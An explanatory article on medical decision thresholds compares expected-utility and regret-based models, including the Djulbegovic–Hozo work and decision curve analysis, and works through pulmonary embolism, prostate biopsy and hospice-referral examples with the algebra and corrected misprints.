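# Regret-based and dual-processing decision thresholds as alternatives to expected utility

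## Decision thresholds and the two ways of being wrong

A decision threshold is the probability of a bad condition above which acting against it is better than not acting. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors often have to decide whether to treat a patient before they know whether the patient is ill. In 1975 two physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, showed how to compute the probability of disease above which treatment is the better choice. They used expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. It assigns each possible outcome a number for how good it is (its utility), weights that number by the outcome's probability, and ranks the options by their totals.

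Since the late 1990s the hematologist Benjamin Djulbegovic, the mathematician Iztok Hozo and their co-workers have developed decision thresholds based on regret and intuition, because expected-utility thresholds are often far from the ones doctors seem to use. The same arithmetic applies to any choice between acting and holding back when nobody knows whether the relevant condition is present, such as whether to evacuate a town ahead of a storm or release an AI system that may be dangerous. The models grew out of one clinical decision, which is also the easiest example for seeing how they work.

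### The four outcomes and the expected utility threshold

A patient with chest pain and shortness of breath may have a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The tests were inconclusive and no further test is available. The doctor can give or withhold anticoagulants, drugs that keep blood from clotting. The patient either has a clot or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. The table uses the numbering of their utilities from *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018).

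| | Patient has the disease | Patient does not have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | U1 | U2 |
| Do not treat | U3 | U4 |

Any unit will do for the utilities (chance of survival, life expectancy, even money) as long as all four share it. Two differences between them carry everything that follows:

B = U1 − U3, the net benefit: what treatment gains for a patient who has the disease.

H = U4 − U2, the net harm: what treatment costs a patient who does not.

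Anticoagulants can cause bleeding whether or not a patient has a clot, so B must be the net benefit of treating patients with a clot, after subtracting the harm from bleeding.

Now let p be the probability that the patient has the disease. The expected utilities of the two options are

EU(treat) = p·U1 + (1 − p)·U2

EU(do not treat) = p·U3 + (1 − p)·U4

At the threshold probability the doctor is indifferent, so the two are equal:

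p·U1 + (1 − p)·U2 = p·U3 + (1 − p)·U4

Moving the terms in p to the left and the terms in (1 − p) to the right gives

p·(U1 − U3) = (1 − p)·(U4 − U2)

p·B = (1 − p)·H

p·B + p·H = H

p = H/(B + H)

and dividing top and bottom by H gives the form that most of the literature uses:

p = 1/(1 + B/H)

Above this probability the doctor should treat, and below it she should not. The threshold depends only on the ratio of benefit to harm. If the two are equal, it is 50%. *How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a benefit nine times the harm, which makes the threshold 10%. Suppose 100 patients each have a 10% chance of disease, B is nine units and H is one unit. Treating all of them gains nine units for each of the ten who are ill and loses one unit for each of the 90 who are not. The gain and the loss are both 90 units, so 10% is the threshold.

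The formula assumes that no further test is available. For cases where one is, Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Below the "testing" threshold the doctor should neither test nor treat, above the "test-treatment" threshold she should treat without testing, and between the two she should test and act on the result.

### Errors of commission and omission

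Two of the four outcomes are mistakes in hindsight. Treating a patient who does not have the disease is an error of commission, with a loss of H. Failing to treat a patient who does have it is an error of omission, with a loss of B. At the threshold, p·B = (1 − p)·H, so the expected loss from omission equals the expected loss from commission. A doctor who accepts that B is nine times H also accepts treating up to nine people needlessly for each one who needs treatment.

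"Error" here refers to the outcome, not the reasoning. Suppose the threshold is 10% and a patient's probability of disease is 20%. The doctor should treat, even though four out of five such patients will turn out not to have the disease. Treating each of those four is an error of commission that followed from a correct decision. This is acceptable under expected utility theory, but doctors may be troubled by it when they have to face a patient who bled because of unnecessary treatment.

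### Pulmonary embolism: 22% or 95%

Djulbegovic and Hozo return most often to the case of a patient with a possible clot. In *Dual processing model of medical decision-making* (2012), they and their colleagues found a very large gap between calculation and advice in this case.

They put mortality from untreated embolism at 25%. Heparin, the anticoagulant that doctors give first, cuts deaths from embolism by 70 to 90%. This lowers mortality to between 7.5% and 2.5%, so B is between 17.5 and 22.5 percentage points. For H they used the risk of life-threatening bleeding, which reaches 5% in patients with other serious conditions. The least favorable combination gives a B/H ratio of 17.5/5 = 3.5 and a threshold of 1/(1 + 3.5) = 22.2%. The most favorable gives a ratio of 60.8 and a threshold of 1.6%.

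The paper gives the lowest harm as 0.037%, which is probably a misprint for 0.37%. Dividing 22.5 by 0.037 gives a ratio of 608 and a threshold of about 0.16%, but the paper uses a ratio of 60.8 and a threshold of 1.6% throughout, which match a harm of 0.37%. The calculations below therefore use 0.37%. With either figure, the threshold for a typical patient is under 2%.

Djulbegovic and colleagues report, however, that most experts recommend anticoagulants only when the probability of embolism exceeds 95%, and that few clinicians would consider prescribing at probabilities as low as the calculated ones. A 95% threshold implies a B/H of 1/19, meaning that a needless course of anticoagulants would have to be 19 times as bad as a missed embolism. If B is 17.5 percentage points, H would be more than 330 deaths per 100 patients.

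That is absurd, partly because of how the paper counts B. The 17.5 to 22.5 points are deaths from embolism avoided, apparently with no deduction for bleeding in patients who do have a clot. With that deduction, and assuming the same bleeding risk for everyone, the formula reduces to the bleeding risk divided by the embolism deaths avoided, the form Djulbegovic and colleagues adopted in 2018. The worst-case threshold then rises from 22.2% to 28.6%. To reach 95%, the bleeding risk would have to be 16.6%, more than three times the worst case in the 2012 paper.

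The 25% mortality figure is not the weak point either. *Pulmonary embolism in hospital practice* (Robinson, 2006) gives an untreated mortality of about 30%, which would lower the thresholds slightly.

The 95% figure is more doubtful. The 2012 paper cites three sources for it, but one of them, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of strategies for the diagnosis of suspected pulmonary embolism* (Roy, Colombet and colleagues, 2005), uses different numbers. It pooled 48 studies of diagnostic tests and counted an embolism as confirmed when its probability after testing was above 85% and as excluded when it was below 5%. These are thresholds for deciding that the diagnosis is settled and testing can stop. The right threshold for treating straight away is higher when a doctor still has a scan available than when no tests remain.

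How much higher is easy to work out. Imagine a scan with no risks of its own that detects 90% of embolisms and correctly clears 95% of patients without one. Treating at once beats scanning first only if the embolisms that the scan would miss cost more than the needless treatments it would prevent:

p·0.10·B > (1 − p)·0.95·H

This holds only above a probability of 73% with the worst-case figures and 13.5% with the best-case figures. The table shows the results, and each row after the first is recalculated from the 2012 figures with one thing changed.

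| Assumption | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 figures, lowest harm read as 0.37% | 1.6% | 22.2% |
| Untreated mortality of 30% instead of 25% | 1.4% | 19.2% |
| Bleeding also subtracted for patients with a clot | 1.6% | 28.6% |
| Scan available; threshold for treating without it | 13.5% | 73.1% |

Some of the gap between 22% and 95% probably arises because the first is a no-test threshold and the second is a standard for finishing the diagnosis. That is unlikely to explain all of it, because even the scan leaves the threshold under 14% for the typical patient, and the 2012 paper is explicitly about doctors whose tests have been inconclusive. The paper's evidence that such doctors hold back is thin, though, consisting of an appeal to clinical experience and a citation of an earlier paper by the same authors.

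*What constitutes high risk for venous thromboembolism?* (Mittman, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures such a gap in a related decision, whether to give preventive anticoagulants to hospital inpatients who have no known clot but might develop one. In its decision model, the drugs do more good than harm once the risk of a clot reaches 0.3%, and they are worth the money, at $100,000 per year of healthy life, once it reaches 1%. When 214 hospital doctors were asked what probability they would call high risk, their median answer was 5%. But in the same hospitals' records for 47,889 patients, half of those with a predicted risk of 1.25% received the drugs, and Mittman and colleagues take this as the risk at which doctors were indifferent.

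Doctors' stated threshold was about 17 times the one calculated from health effects alone. The threshold implied by their prescribing was about four times that calculated value, and close to the one calculated with costs included. Prescribing habits and hospital policy could produce the same pattern without any doctor weighing risks, so 1.25% is a rough estimate. It is still a reason to be careful with the 95%, which comes from published advice and not from records of treatment.

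### What an alternative could change

A gap between calculated and actual thresholds is not by itself evidence against expected utility, because the theory is normative. It describes what a consistent decision maker ought to do, and doctors may fall short of that. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and Dale, who do not champion the theory, acknowledge in *Rational decision making in medicine* (2018) that no other known theory of choice satisfies all the mathematical axioms of rational decision making.

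The gap can also be explained within the theory. Djulbegovic and colleagues (2018) offer two such explanations and illustrate them with rivaroxaban, an anticoagulant, for patients who have already had one clot and might have another. In the trial data they use, 7.1% of patients on placebo had a recurrence, and the drug cut recurrences by 81.2% but carried a 4.8% risk of bleeding. If "disease" means the new clot, the clot enters the calculation twice, once as the probability of disease and again in the utilities, and the threshold is 0.048/(0.812 × 0.071) = 83%. If "disease" instead means a tendency to form clots, which every patient is assumed to have, the useful threshold is the risk of recurrence above which the drug's benefit exceeds its harm, which is 0.048/0.812 = 5.9%.

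Their other explanation is that patients may not value the two harms equally. Most regard a bleed as about three-quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the 5.9% threshold to 4.4%. For a patient at the extreme, who would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, it falls to 0.3%. But this adjustment works in the wrong direction to explain the embolism puzzle, because patients who fear clots more than bleeding should want treatment at lower probabilities, and the experts recommend waiting for higher ones.

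There are therefore three ways to get a threshold closer to the advice. The first keeps the formula but sets B and H to the values a particular doctor or patient puts on the outcomes, instead of the averages from trials. This is still expected utility. The second changes how losses are felt, for instance by letting a large loss weigh more than in proportion to its size, or by letting harm from acting weigh more than equal harm from not acting. The calculated ratio of 3.5 might then feel like a ratio well below one, and the threshold would rise past 50%. The third changes the rule that combines the numbers, by ignoring probabilities altogether or by averaging the calculated answer with a quicker, intuitive one. Djulbegovic and Hozo's proposals, which explain the gap by regret and intuition, draw on all three and differ a good deal in how far they depart from H/(B + H).

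## The basic regret threshold and why it equals the expected utility threshold

The simplest regret model keeps the formula H/(B + H) but derives B and H from regret. Regret is the utility of the best choice in hindsight minus the utility of the choice made. A doctor has to anticipate regret because she decides before she knows whether the patient is ill.

Economists built theories of choice on anticipated regret in the early 1980s, and medical writers soon took up the idea. Feinstein (1985) called it chagrin in *The 'chagrin factor' and qualitative decision analysis*. Heckerling, Tape and Wigton (1992) studied 52 physicians who ordered chest x-rays for 886 emergency patients, and found that anticipated regret influenced their decisions (*Relation of Physicians' Predicted Probabilities of Pneumonia to Their Utilities*). In *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis*, Tsalatsanis,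 Hozo and colleagues (2010) proposed a way to measure regret and derive a decision threshold from it.

### The regret of each outcome

The table gives the regret of the four outcomes.

| | Patient has the disease | Patient does not have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 0 | U4 − U2 = H |
| Do not treat | U1 − U3 = B | 0 |

The zeros are for choices that were right given whether the patient had the disease, even if the outcome was bad. If a patient with a clot bleeds after taking anticoagulants, the regret in the model is still zero, because treating patients with a clot is better on average than leaving them untreated.

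Weighting each regret by its probability gives the expected regrets (ERg):

ERg(treat) = (1 − p)·H

ERg(do not treat) = p·B

The doctor is indifferent when the expected regrets of treating and not treating are equal, which gives p·B = (1 − p)·H. This is the same equation as in the expected utility derivation, so the threshold is again p = H/(B + H). With the worst-case figures for pulmonary embolism (B = 17.5 and H = 5), the threshold is 22.2%, where both expected regrets are 3.9. At a probability of 30%, the expected regret is 3.5 for treating and 5.25 for not treating, so the doctor should treat.

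If a doctor would feel no regret over unnecessary treatment (H = 0), the formula gives a threshold of 0/(B + 0) = 0%. She loses nothing by treating a healthy patient, so she should treat whenever there is any chance of disease. Tsalatsanis and colleagues mistakenly give the threshold in this case as 100%, which would mean that she should treat only when certain of the disease. The threshold is 100% when she would feel no regret over failing to treat (B = 0).

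### Why the two rules always agree

The match is not a coincidence of this particular table. Imagine a doctor who always knows whether the patient is ill. She treats all the patients who are ill and none of the others, so her expected utility is p·U1 + (1 − p)·U4. The expected regret of any option is the amount by which it falls short of hers:

ERg(treat) = [p·U1 + (1 − p)·U4] − EU(treat)

ERg(do not treat) = [p·U1 + (1 − p)·U4] − EU(do not treat)

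The quantity in square brackets is the same in both lines, so the option with the higher expected utility always has the lower expected regret. Adding more options or more possible conditions does not change this.

The proof assumes that regret is proportional to the loss and that the probability of the condition, p, does not depend on what the doctor does. The second assumption is safe when p is the chance that a patient already has a clot, but it fails when p is the chance of a future event that treatment might prevent.

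Under both assumptions, regret does not change the threshold when B and H come from clinical trials. It makes a difference only if B and H come from another source, and Tsalatsanis and colleagues propose taking them from the doctor's own feelings.

### Rating regret on two scales

The standard methods for measuring preferences are slow and demanding. In a "standard gamble", people say what risk of death they would accept to get rid of a condition, and in a "time trade-off", they say how many years of life they would give up. Tsalatsanis and colleagues argue that both methods can give biased answers. A single 0-to-100 rating is easier but doesn't measure trade-offs, so they use two ratings, one for each error. They modeled the scales on those patients use to rate pain.

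As a stand-in for B, the doctor rates how much she would regret failing to give a treatment that, in retrospect, she should have given. As a stand-in for H, she rates how much she would regret giving a treatment that she should not have given. Both scales run from 0 (no regret) to 100 (the most regret she could feel).

Suppose she answers 60 for the omission and 30 for the commission. She regards failing to treat as twice as bad as treating needlessly, and her threshold is

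30/(60 + 30) = 33%

Only the ratio of the two answers matters, so answers of 100 and 50 would give the same threshold. Tsalatsanis and colleagues also describe two hypothetical physicians. One answers 50 and 10, which gives a threshold of 16.7%, and the other answers 70 and 60, which gives a threshold of 46%.

They defend these broad questions on the grounds that most treatments have several good and bad effects, and there is no accepted way to add them up. A single rating lets the doctor judge the treatment as a whole, using both intuition and calculation. They also argue that thinking about regret makes the doctor consider the consequences of being wrong.

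The ratings are imprecise for low thresholds, however. With whole-number answers, the lowest threshold above zero is 1/101, or just under 1%, so the ratings cannot produce the 0.3% threshold calculated for preventive anticoagulants in hospital inpatients. A doctor who rates the omission at 100 nearly doubles her threshold by rating the commission at 2 instead of 1.

A more serious problem is that for any threshold from 0 to 100%, some pair of ratings produces it. A doctor who follows the advice to withhold anticoagulants until embolism is 95% likely would fit the model by rating a missed embolism at 5 and needless treatment at 95. Finding a pair that matches one doctor's behavior is therefore no evidence for the model. The useful test is to collect the ratings first and then see whether they predict what doctors do.

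Ratings may also contain factual mistakes. Researchers interviewed physicians in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh for *Intuitive weights of harm for therapeutic decision making in smear-negative pulmonary Tuberculosis*. These physicians gave more weight to missing a case than to treating someone without the disease. They also overestimated deaths from the treatment eightfold. If the true benefit is nine times the harm, an eightfold overestimate of the harm raises the threshold from 10% to 47%. On the regret scales, that error would appear as a preference. Here, adjusting the physicians' weights for their regret had only a small effect, which suggests that overestimating deaths was the bigger problem.

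### Decision curves in terms of regret

Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curve analysis in 2006 to judge whether a diagnostic test or a prediction model is worth using. It compares acting on the test with two simpler policies, treating everybody and treating nobody. It scores each policy by its net benefit, which counts the patients it correctly treats and subtracts the ones it treats needlessly, after converting the second into units of the first. The conversion rate comes from the threshold probability, written here as t:

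net benefit = true positives/n − (false positives/n) × t/(1 − t)

where n is the number of patients, a true positive is a patient with the disease whom the policy treats, and a false positive is a patient without it whom the policy treats. At a threshold of 10%, t/(1 − t) is 1/9, so nine needless treatments cancel out one necessary one.

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) uses an imaginary study of men with high levels of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood that can be a sign of prostate cancer. Doctors have to decide which of the men should have a biopsy. Of every 100 men, 10 have a high-grade cancer. A further test detects 40% of these cancers and correctly clears 90% of the other men. The table shows the results at a threshold of 10%, with regret counted in units of one missed cancer.

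| Policy, per 100 men | Cancers missed | Needless biopsies | Regret | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy nobody | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Biopsy everybody | 0 | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Biopsy those who test positive | 6 | 9 | 7 | 3 |

The net benefit of each policy is the amount by which it reduces regret compared with doing nothing. Tsalatsanis and colleagues call this reduction the net expected regret difference and prove that it is always the same as net benefit. Let S be the share of patients with the disease whom the policy treats, and F the share of patients without it whom the policy treats. After dividing by B, the expected regret of treating nobody is p. That of following the policy is

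p·(1 − S) + (1 − p)·F·t/(1 − t)

Subtracting this from p leaves

p·S − (1 − p)·F·t/(1 − t)

which is the net benefit formula. Tsalatsanis and colleagues point out that the regret derivation is shorter, because two of the four outcomes are zero from the start. Andrew Vickers, one of the inventors of decision curve analysis, was a co-author.

A decision curve repeats the comparison at every threshold in a reasonable range. In the imaginary study, the test is the best policy for thresholds between about 7% and 31%. Below that range it is better to biopsy every man, and above it to biopsy none.

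The main disagreement is over how to use the curves. Vickers and colleagues describe them as a research tool that is not for direct use in the clinic. They show researchers whether a test does well across all the thresholds that doctors might reasonably hold. Tsalatsanis and colleagues want to use them with individual patients, by asking the doctor for her two ratings and reading off the best policy at her threshold.

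They illustrate this with a prediction model for prostate biopsy, which had the lowest expected regret at thresholds from 8% to about 43%. For a patient with a 20% chance of cancer, the physician with the 16.7% threshold should use the model and therefore recommend a biopsy. The physician with the 46% threshold should not biopsy anyone and can ignore the model. Tsalatsanis and colleagues then add a step in which a doctor can tolerate some regret.

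The same patient gets opposite advice from two doctors who may agree on every fact. This would be reasonable if the threshold reflected what the patient wants, but here it comes from the doctor. The 46% figure is also hard to defend. Tsalatsanis and colleagues thought, from talking to clinicians, that thresholds between 10% and 40% were reasonable for biopsy, and Vickers and colleagues would not go above 20%. The method has no step for questioning a threshold outside these ranges.

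### Referral to hospice

Tsalatsanis, Barnes and colleagues (2011), in *Extensions to Regret-based Decision Curve Analysis*, applied the same approach to a harder choice, whether to refer a patient to hospice. Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, covers hospice care for patients with a life expectancy of six months or less. Many patients enter hospice only days before they die, and some live for years after referral.

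The SUPPORT statistical model estimates a seriously ill hospital patient's chance of surviving 180 days from the diagnosis, age, time in hospital and physiological measurements. It is fairly accurate, in that given one patient who died within 180 days and one who survived, it assigns the higher risk to the one who died about 79% of the time. But a controlled trial found that SUPPORT did not improve care. Tsalatsanis and colleagues suspected this was because nothing connected its predictions to a decision and doctors did not have them at the bedside.

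In their version, "acting" means referring the patient to hospice, and the "disease" is death within six months. An error of omission is continuing treatment for a patient who will die within six months, and an error of commission is referring one who would have lived longer. The patient, a relative or the doctor can rate the regret each error would cause. A patient who rates omission at 50 and commission at 25 has a threshold of 33%, and should choose hospice if the chance of dying within six months is above 33%.

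The decision curves came from the records of 8,329 patients. For someone with a threshold of 10%, the policy with the least regret was to choose hospice without consulting SUPPORT. At 40% it was to follow SUPPORT's prediction, and above about 92% it was to continue treatment regardless. Tsalatsanis and colleagues built a website that collects the ratings, calculates the risk and makes a recommendation. In their simulated case, it advises a patient with a threshold of 29% and an 85% risk of death to choose hospice. Users can choose not to see the probabilities. The website had not yet been tried on real patients when the paper came out.

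The paper also allows for harms that treatment and hospice cause regardless of the patient's life expectancy. If continuing treatment is more harmful than hospice by D, the regret of omission rises to B + D and the regret of commission falls to H − D, so the threshold becomes (H − D)/(B + H). The published formula omits a pair of brackets and so subtracts both harms from H, although part of the appendix gives it correctly. With B rated 50, H rated 25, a treatment harm of 15 and a hospice harm of 5, the correct threshold is 20%, but the misprinted formula gives 7.7%.

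Even the correct formula may count the same harms twice. The question about commission asks how much the patient would regret being harmed by hospice care, so the answer should already reflect those harms.

### When treatment changes the probability

Regret and expected utility give different answers once treatment can prevent the event that p refers to. Hozo, Tsalatsanis and Djulbegovic (2018), in *Expected utility versus expected regret theory versions of decision curve analysis*, derived thresholds for this situation. They describe the effect of treatment by its relative risk reduction (RRR), the proportion of events that it prevents. An untreated patient has the event with probability p, and a treated patient with probability p·(1 − RRR). U1 is now the utility of a treated patient who has the event anyway, U2 is that of a treated patient who does not, and Δ = U1 − U2. The thresholds are

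expected utility: H/(B + H − RRR·Δ)

regret: H/(B + H − RRR·H)

If treatment has no effect on the risk, both reduce to H/(B + H). Otherwise they differ unless Δ happens to equal H.

Hozo and colleagues used the SUPPORT data to compare policies under expected utility and regret, where "treating" means continuing to treat the disease and the alternative is hospice. They set Δ at 5% of H, a value they call arbitrary. Under expected utility, following the prediction model was almost always the best policy, whatever the relative risk reduction. Under regret, sending everyone to hospice became the best policy as the threshold rose.

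They prefer the regret version, partly because it does not require estimating Δ. They also point out that official guidelines, such as those for colorectal cancer screening, are based on expected utility models and might have been different under regret.

But the difference comes from how they count regret, not from regret itself. Their calculation assigns a regret of H to every treated patient who does not have the event, including patients whose event the treatment prevented. Treating those patients was right in hindsight, so the regret for them should be zero.

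Counting them properly means splitting patients into three groups:

- A share p·(1 − RRR) will have the event with or without treatment. Failing to treat them loses U1 − U3 = B.
- A share p·RRR will have the event only if untreated. Failing to treat them loses U2 − U3 = B − Δ.
- A share 1 − p will not have the event in either case. Treating them loses H.

If treatment is the better choice for both of the first two groups, the expected regret of treating is (1 − p)·H, and the expected regret of not treating is p·(B − RRR·Δ). They are equal at p = H/(B + H − RRR·Δ), which is the expected utility threshold.

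If the event is death, Δ should be negative, because a treated patient who dies should be worse off than one who survives. Hozo and colleagues use a positive 5%, which makes the patient who dies slightly better off. The table uses the ratings of 60 and 30 from the earlier example and shows how the threshold changes as treatment becomes more effective. The last column is for the case where a treated patient who has the event is 60 units worse off than one who does not.

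| Events prevented (RRR) | Regret formula | Expected utility, Δ = 5% of H | Expected utility, Δ = −60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 25% | 36.4% | 33.5% | 28.6% |
| 50% | 40.0% | 33.6% | 25.0% |
| 100% | 50.0% | 33.9% | 20.0% |

The regret formula makes doctors more reluctant to use a treatment the better it works. Vickers and colleagues describe a more sensible relationship, in which the threshold for treating falls as the treatment works better. In their example, a drug has a 1% risk of a side effect as bad as the heart attack it is meant to prevent. If it prevents 10% of heart attacks, the threshold is 10%, and if it prevents 20%, the threshold is 5%.

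The regret formula is the expected utility formula with Δ set equal to H, so it doesn't avoid the need for Δ either. Δ can equal H only if U1 equals U4, which means that a treated patient who has the event is as well off as an untreated patient who never has it.

One possible defense is that a doctor usually cannot tell whether a treated patient who stays well was saved by the treatment or never needed it, so she might feel some regret about all such patients. This psychological claim would need evidence that doctors regret successful prevention as much as they regret unnecessary treatment, and Hozo and colleagues offer none. Hozo and Djulbegovic later returned to the problem in *Generalised decision curve analysis for explicit comparison of treatment effects* (2023), noting that existing versions of decision curve analysis still did not model treatment effects explicitly.

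## Regret out of proportion to the loss, and regret without probabilities

Regret and expected utility give the same threshold if regret is proportional to the loss, but people may not feel regret that way. A mistake that kills a patient may cause far more than ten times the regret of a mistake a tenth as bad. In 1982 David Bell and, independently, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published versions of regret theory, a theory of choice that allows for this.

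In regret theory, the value of an outcome depends partly on what the other option would have given. A person rejoices if her own outcome is the better one and feels regret if it is the worse one. Fujii and Osaki (2018), in *Regret-sensitive treatment decisions*, apply Bell's version of the theory to medicine:

value = U(chosen) + k·g(U(chosen) − U(forgone))

The function g increases with the difference between the two outcomes, giving rejoicing when the difference is positive and regret when it is negative. The weight k measures how much regret and rejoicing matter to this person. When k = 0, the formula gives ordinary utility.

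Suppose the patient has the disease. Treating is worth U1 + k·g(B), since the doctor rejoices at having gained B, and not treating is worth U3 + k·g(−B), since she regrets having lost it. Treating is therefore better by

B + k·[g(B) − g(−B)]

If the patient does not have the disease, not treating is better by the same expression with H in place of B. Let Q(x) stand for x + k·[g(x) − g(−x)]. The doctor is indifferent when

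p·Q(B) = (1 − p)·Q(H)

so the threshold is

p = Q(H)/(Q(H) + Q(B))

Q is the regret function. If it is a straight line through zero, the threshold is H/(B + H) again.

### What a curved regret function does

A simple curved example is Q(x) = x², which makes a loss twice as large count four times as much. It is the extreme case in which regret and rejoicing are so strong that the utilities hardly count. The table compares it with a straight line and with a square root, which makes large losses count less than proportionally.

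| B/H | Q(x) = x (expected utility) | Q(x) = x² | Q(x) = √x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 1.2% | 25% |
| 3.5 | 22.2% | 7.5% | 34.8% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1/4 | 80% | 94.1% | 66.7% |

Squaring the losses gives the larger one more weight relative to the smaller. If missing the disease is worse than treating needlessly, the doctor treats at a lower probability of disease than expected utility recommends. If treating needlessly is worse, she treats only at a higher probability.

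Squaring regret makes the embolism puzzle harder, because it moves the threshold even further below the 95% that the experts advise waiting for. With the worst-case figures, where B is 3.5 times H, the threshold falls from 22% to 7.5%. For the typical patient, it falls from 1.6% to about 0.03%.

A square root raises the threshold, but not far enough, and no other choice of Q could raise it to 50%. Q always increases, so when B is larger than H, Q(B) is larger than Q(H) and the threshold stays below 50%. The 95% figure would require either different values of B and H or a regret that depends on which error caused the loss as well as on its size.

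### How much a person minds regret

Fujii and Osaki prove that, when B is at least as large as H, a larger k lowers the threshold if [g(x) − g(−x)]/x increases with x. This condition means that regret and rejoicing grow more than in proportion to the difference between the outcomes. If they grow less than in proportion, a larger k raises the threshold.

The proof is short. Write G(x) for g(x) − g(−x). The threshold is

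p = (H + k·G(H))/(B + H + k·G(B) + k·G(H))

and its slope with respect to k has the same sign as B·G(H) − H·G(B). That is negative when G(B)/B is larger than G(H)/H. The same line of algebra covers the case that Fujii and Osaki leave out. When H is larger than B, a more than proportional g makes people more reluctant to accept treatment.

Their example is a patient with a cough and a fever, which could be a cold or something serious such as pneumonia. They set B at 0.45, H at 0.2 and g(x) at x³, and the patient thinks there is a 25% chance of serious illness. The answer is sensitive to k. At k = 0 the threshold is 30.8%, so he should stay at home. At k = 1, the weight in the original theories, it is 25.5%, so he should still stay at home, but only just. At k = 3 it is 19.9%, so he should see a doctor.

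The example also shows a drawback of leaving expected utility. In the original formula, the choice of unit for the utilities doesn't affect the threshold, but here it does. If B and H were expressed as 45 and 20 on a scale of 0 to 100, the same k and g would give a threshold of 8.1% instead of 19.9%, even though nothing about the patient has changed. The weight k therefore has meaning only relative to the scale of the utilities, and anyone who measures it has to keep that scale fixed.

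Fujii and Osaki say their work differs from that of Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues in two ways. First, the earlier papers assumed a linear regret function, which Fujii and Osaki point out leads back to expected utility. Second, the earlier papers relied on "acceptable regret", a limit on how much loss a person will tolerate, whereas Fujii and Osaki derive the threshold itself and examine how it responds to regret. The point about linearity is right and important. The second contrast fits the two papers they cite, from 1999 and 2008, but Tsalatsanis and colleagues had derived a threshold directly from regret in 2010.

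Fujii and Osaki also suggest that regret could explain why governments spend more on public health care than they forecast. If planners assume expected utility but patients anticipate regret, more patients will seek treatment than the planners expect. Patients who are more prone to regret would also get more out of a system that everyone pays for, so Fujii and Osaki propose fees that rise with each visit. They have no data on any of this. Their argument also depends on B being larger than H, which they call an innocuous assumption. It is probably innocuous for a visit to the doctor, but not for a dangerous operation on someone who may be well.

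### Evidence that regret is convex

The case for a convex regret function comes mostly from choices about money. Bell showed that the condition in Fujii and Osaki's theorem can explain why the same people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2023), in *Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet*, connect the condition to a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million.

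Expected utility cannot explain both choices. If the utility of getting nothing is zero, the first choice implies that 0.11·u($1 million) is greater than 0.10·u($5 million), and the second implies the opposite. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan show that regret can explain both choices only if a large difference causes more regret than two smaller differences that add up to it. Any convex function that starts at zero has this property.

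But when experimenters present the same gambles in a way that shows which outcomes the two options share, most people choose as expected utility recommends. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan's regret formula treats the two layouts identically, and they conclude that people who see the shared outcomes are not using regret. That weakens the case for convexity as a stable feature of how people choose. It is also little evidence about how doctors choose. Fujii and Osaki acknowledge that researchers need more evidence to agree on the function's shape.

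### Choosing without probabilities

Raising the power in Q makes the larger loss dominate. At a B/H of 3.5, Q(x) = x¹⁰ gives a threshold of about 0.0004%, so the doctor treats almost everybody. In the limit, she avoids the larger of the two possible losses, and the probability no longer matters. This limit is minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951 for cases where nobody knows the probabilities.

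The largest regret from treating is H and the largest from not treating is B, so the doctor should treat if B is larger than H. With the worst-case embolism figures, the largest regret is 5 from treating and 17.5 from not treating.

Ignoring the probability has the same effect as assuming that it is 50%, because expected utility also recommends treatment at 50% if B is larger than H. That assumption is sometimes reasonable, but a doctor who followed the rule would give a drug with a B slightly larger than its H to every patient, even for a disease that affects one person in a million. The rule is more plausible when there is no track record for estimating a probability, as with the release of a new kind of AI system.

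If the decision covers many similar patients, the doctor can treat some of them and not others. Suppose she treats a share s. In the worst case for withholding treatment, all the patients are ill, and the regret per patient is (1 − s)·B. In the worst case for treating, none of them are, and it is s·H. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

(1 − s)·B = s·H

s = B/(B + H)

The share of patients to treat is one minus the expected utility threshold. For embolism it is 77.8%, which limits regret to at most 3.9 deaths per 100 patients, compared with 5 if the doctor treats everyone. But patients who look identical then get different care. With only one patient, the doctor would have to draw lots, which many patients would find hard to accept.

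Often a doctor knows that the probability lies in some range. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, describe a rule for this case that Manski derived in 2018. They measure regret against the choice of someone who knows the true probability p, instead of someone who knows whether the patient is ill. If t is the expected utility threshold, treating is better than not treating by

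p·B − (1 − p)·H = (B + H)·(p − t)

so a doctor on the wrong side of the threshold loses (B + H) times the distance between p and t. The worst case for treating is the bottom of the range, and the worst case for not treating is the top. She should therefore treat if the middle of the range is above t. For an embolism probability between 5% and 35%, the middle is 20%, just under the threshold of 22.2%, so she should not treat. If she can divide her patients, the same reasoning as before gives a share of about 43%.

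With this kind of regret, even rough knowledge of the probability can reverse the decision. Savage's version, applied to a single patient, would still favor treatment, because the patient may or may not have a clot and B is larger than H.

### Fixed thresholds and imperfect predictions

Doctors usually get their probabilities from a statistical model and compare them with a threshold from a guideline. For example, the American Society of Clinical Oncology has recommended considering preventive drugs for women whose predicted five-year risk of breast cancer is above 1.66%. Dominitz and Manski (posted December 2025, revised July 2026) study how bad the results of this practice could be.

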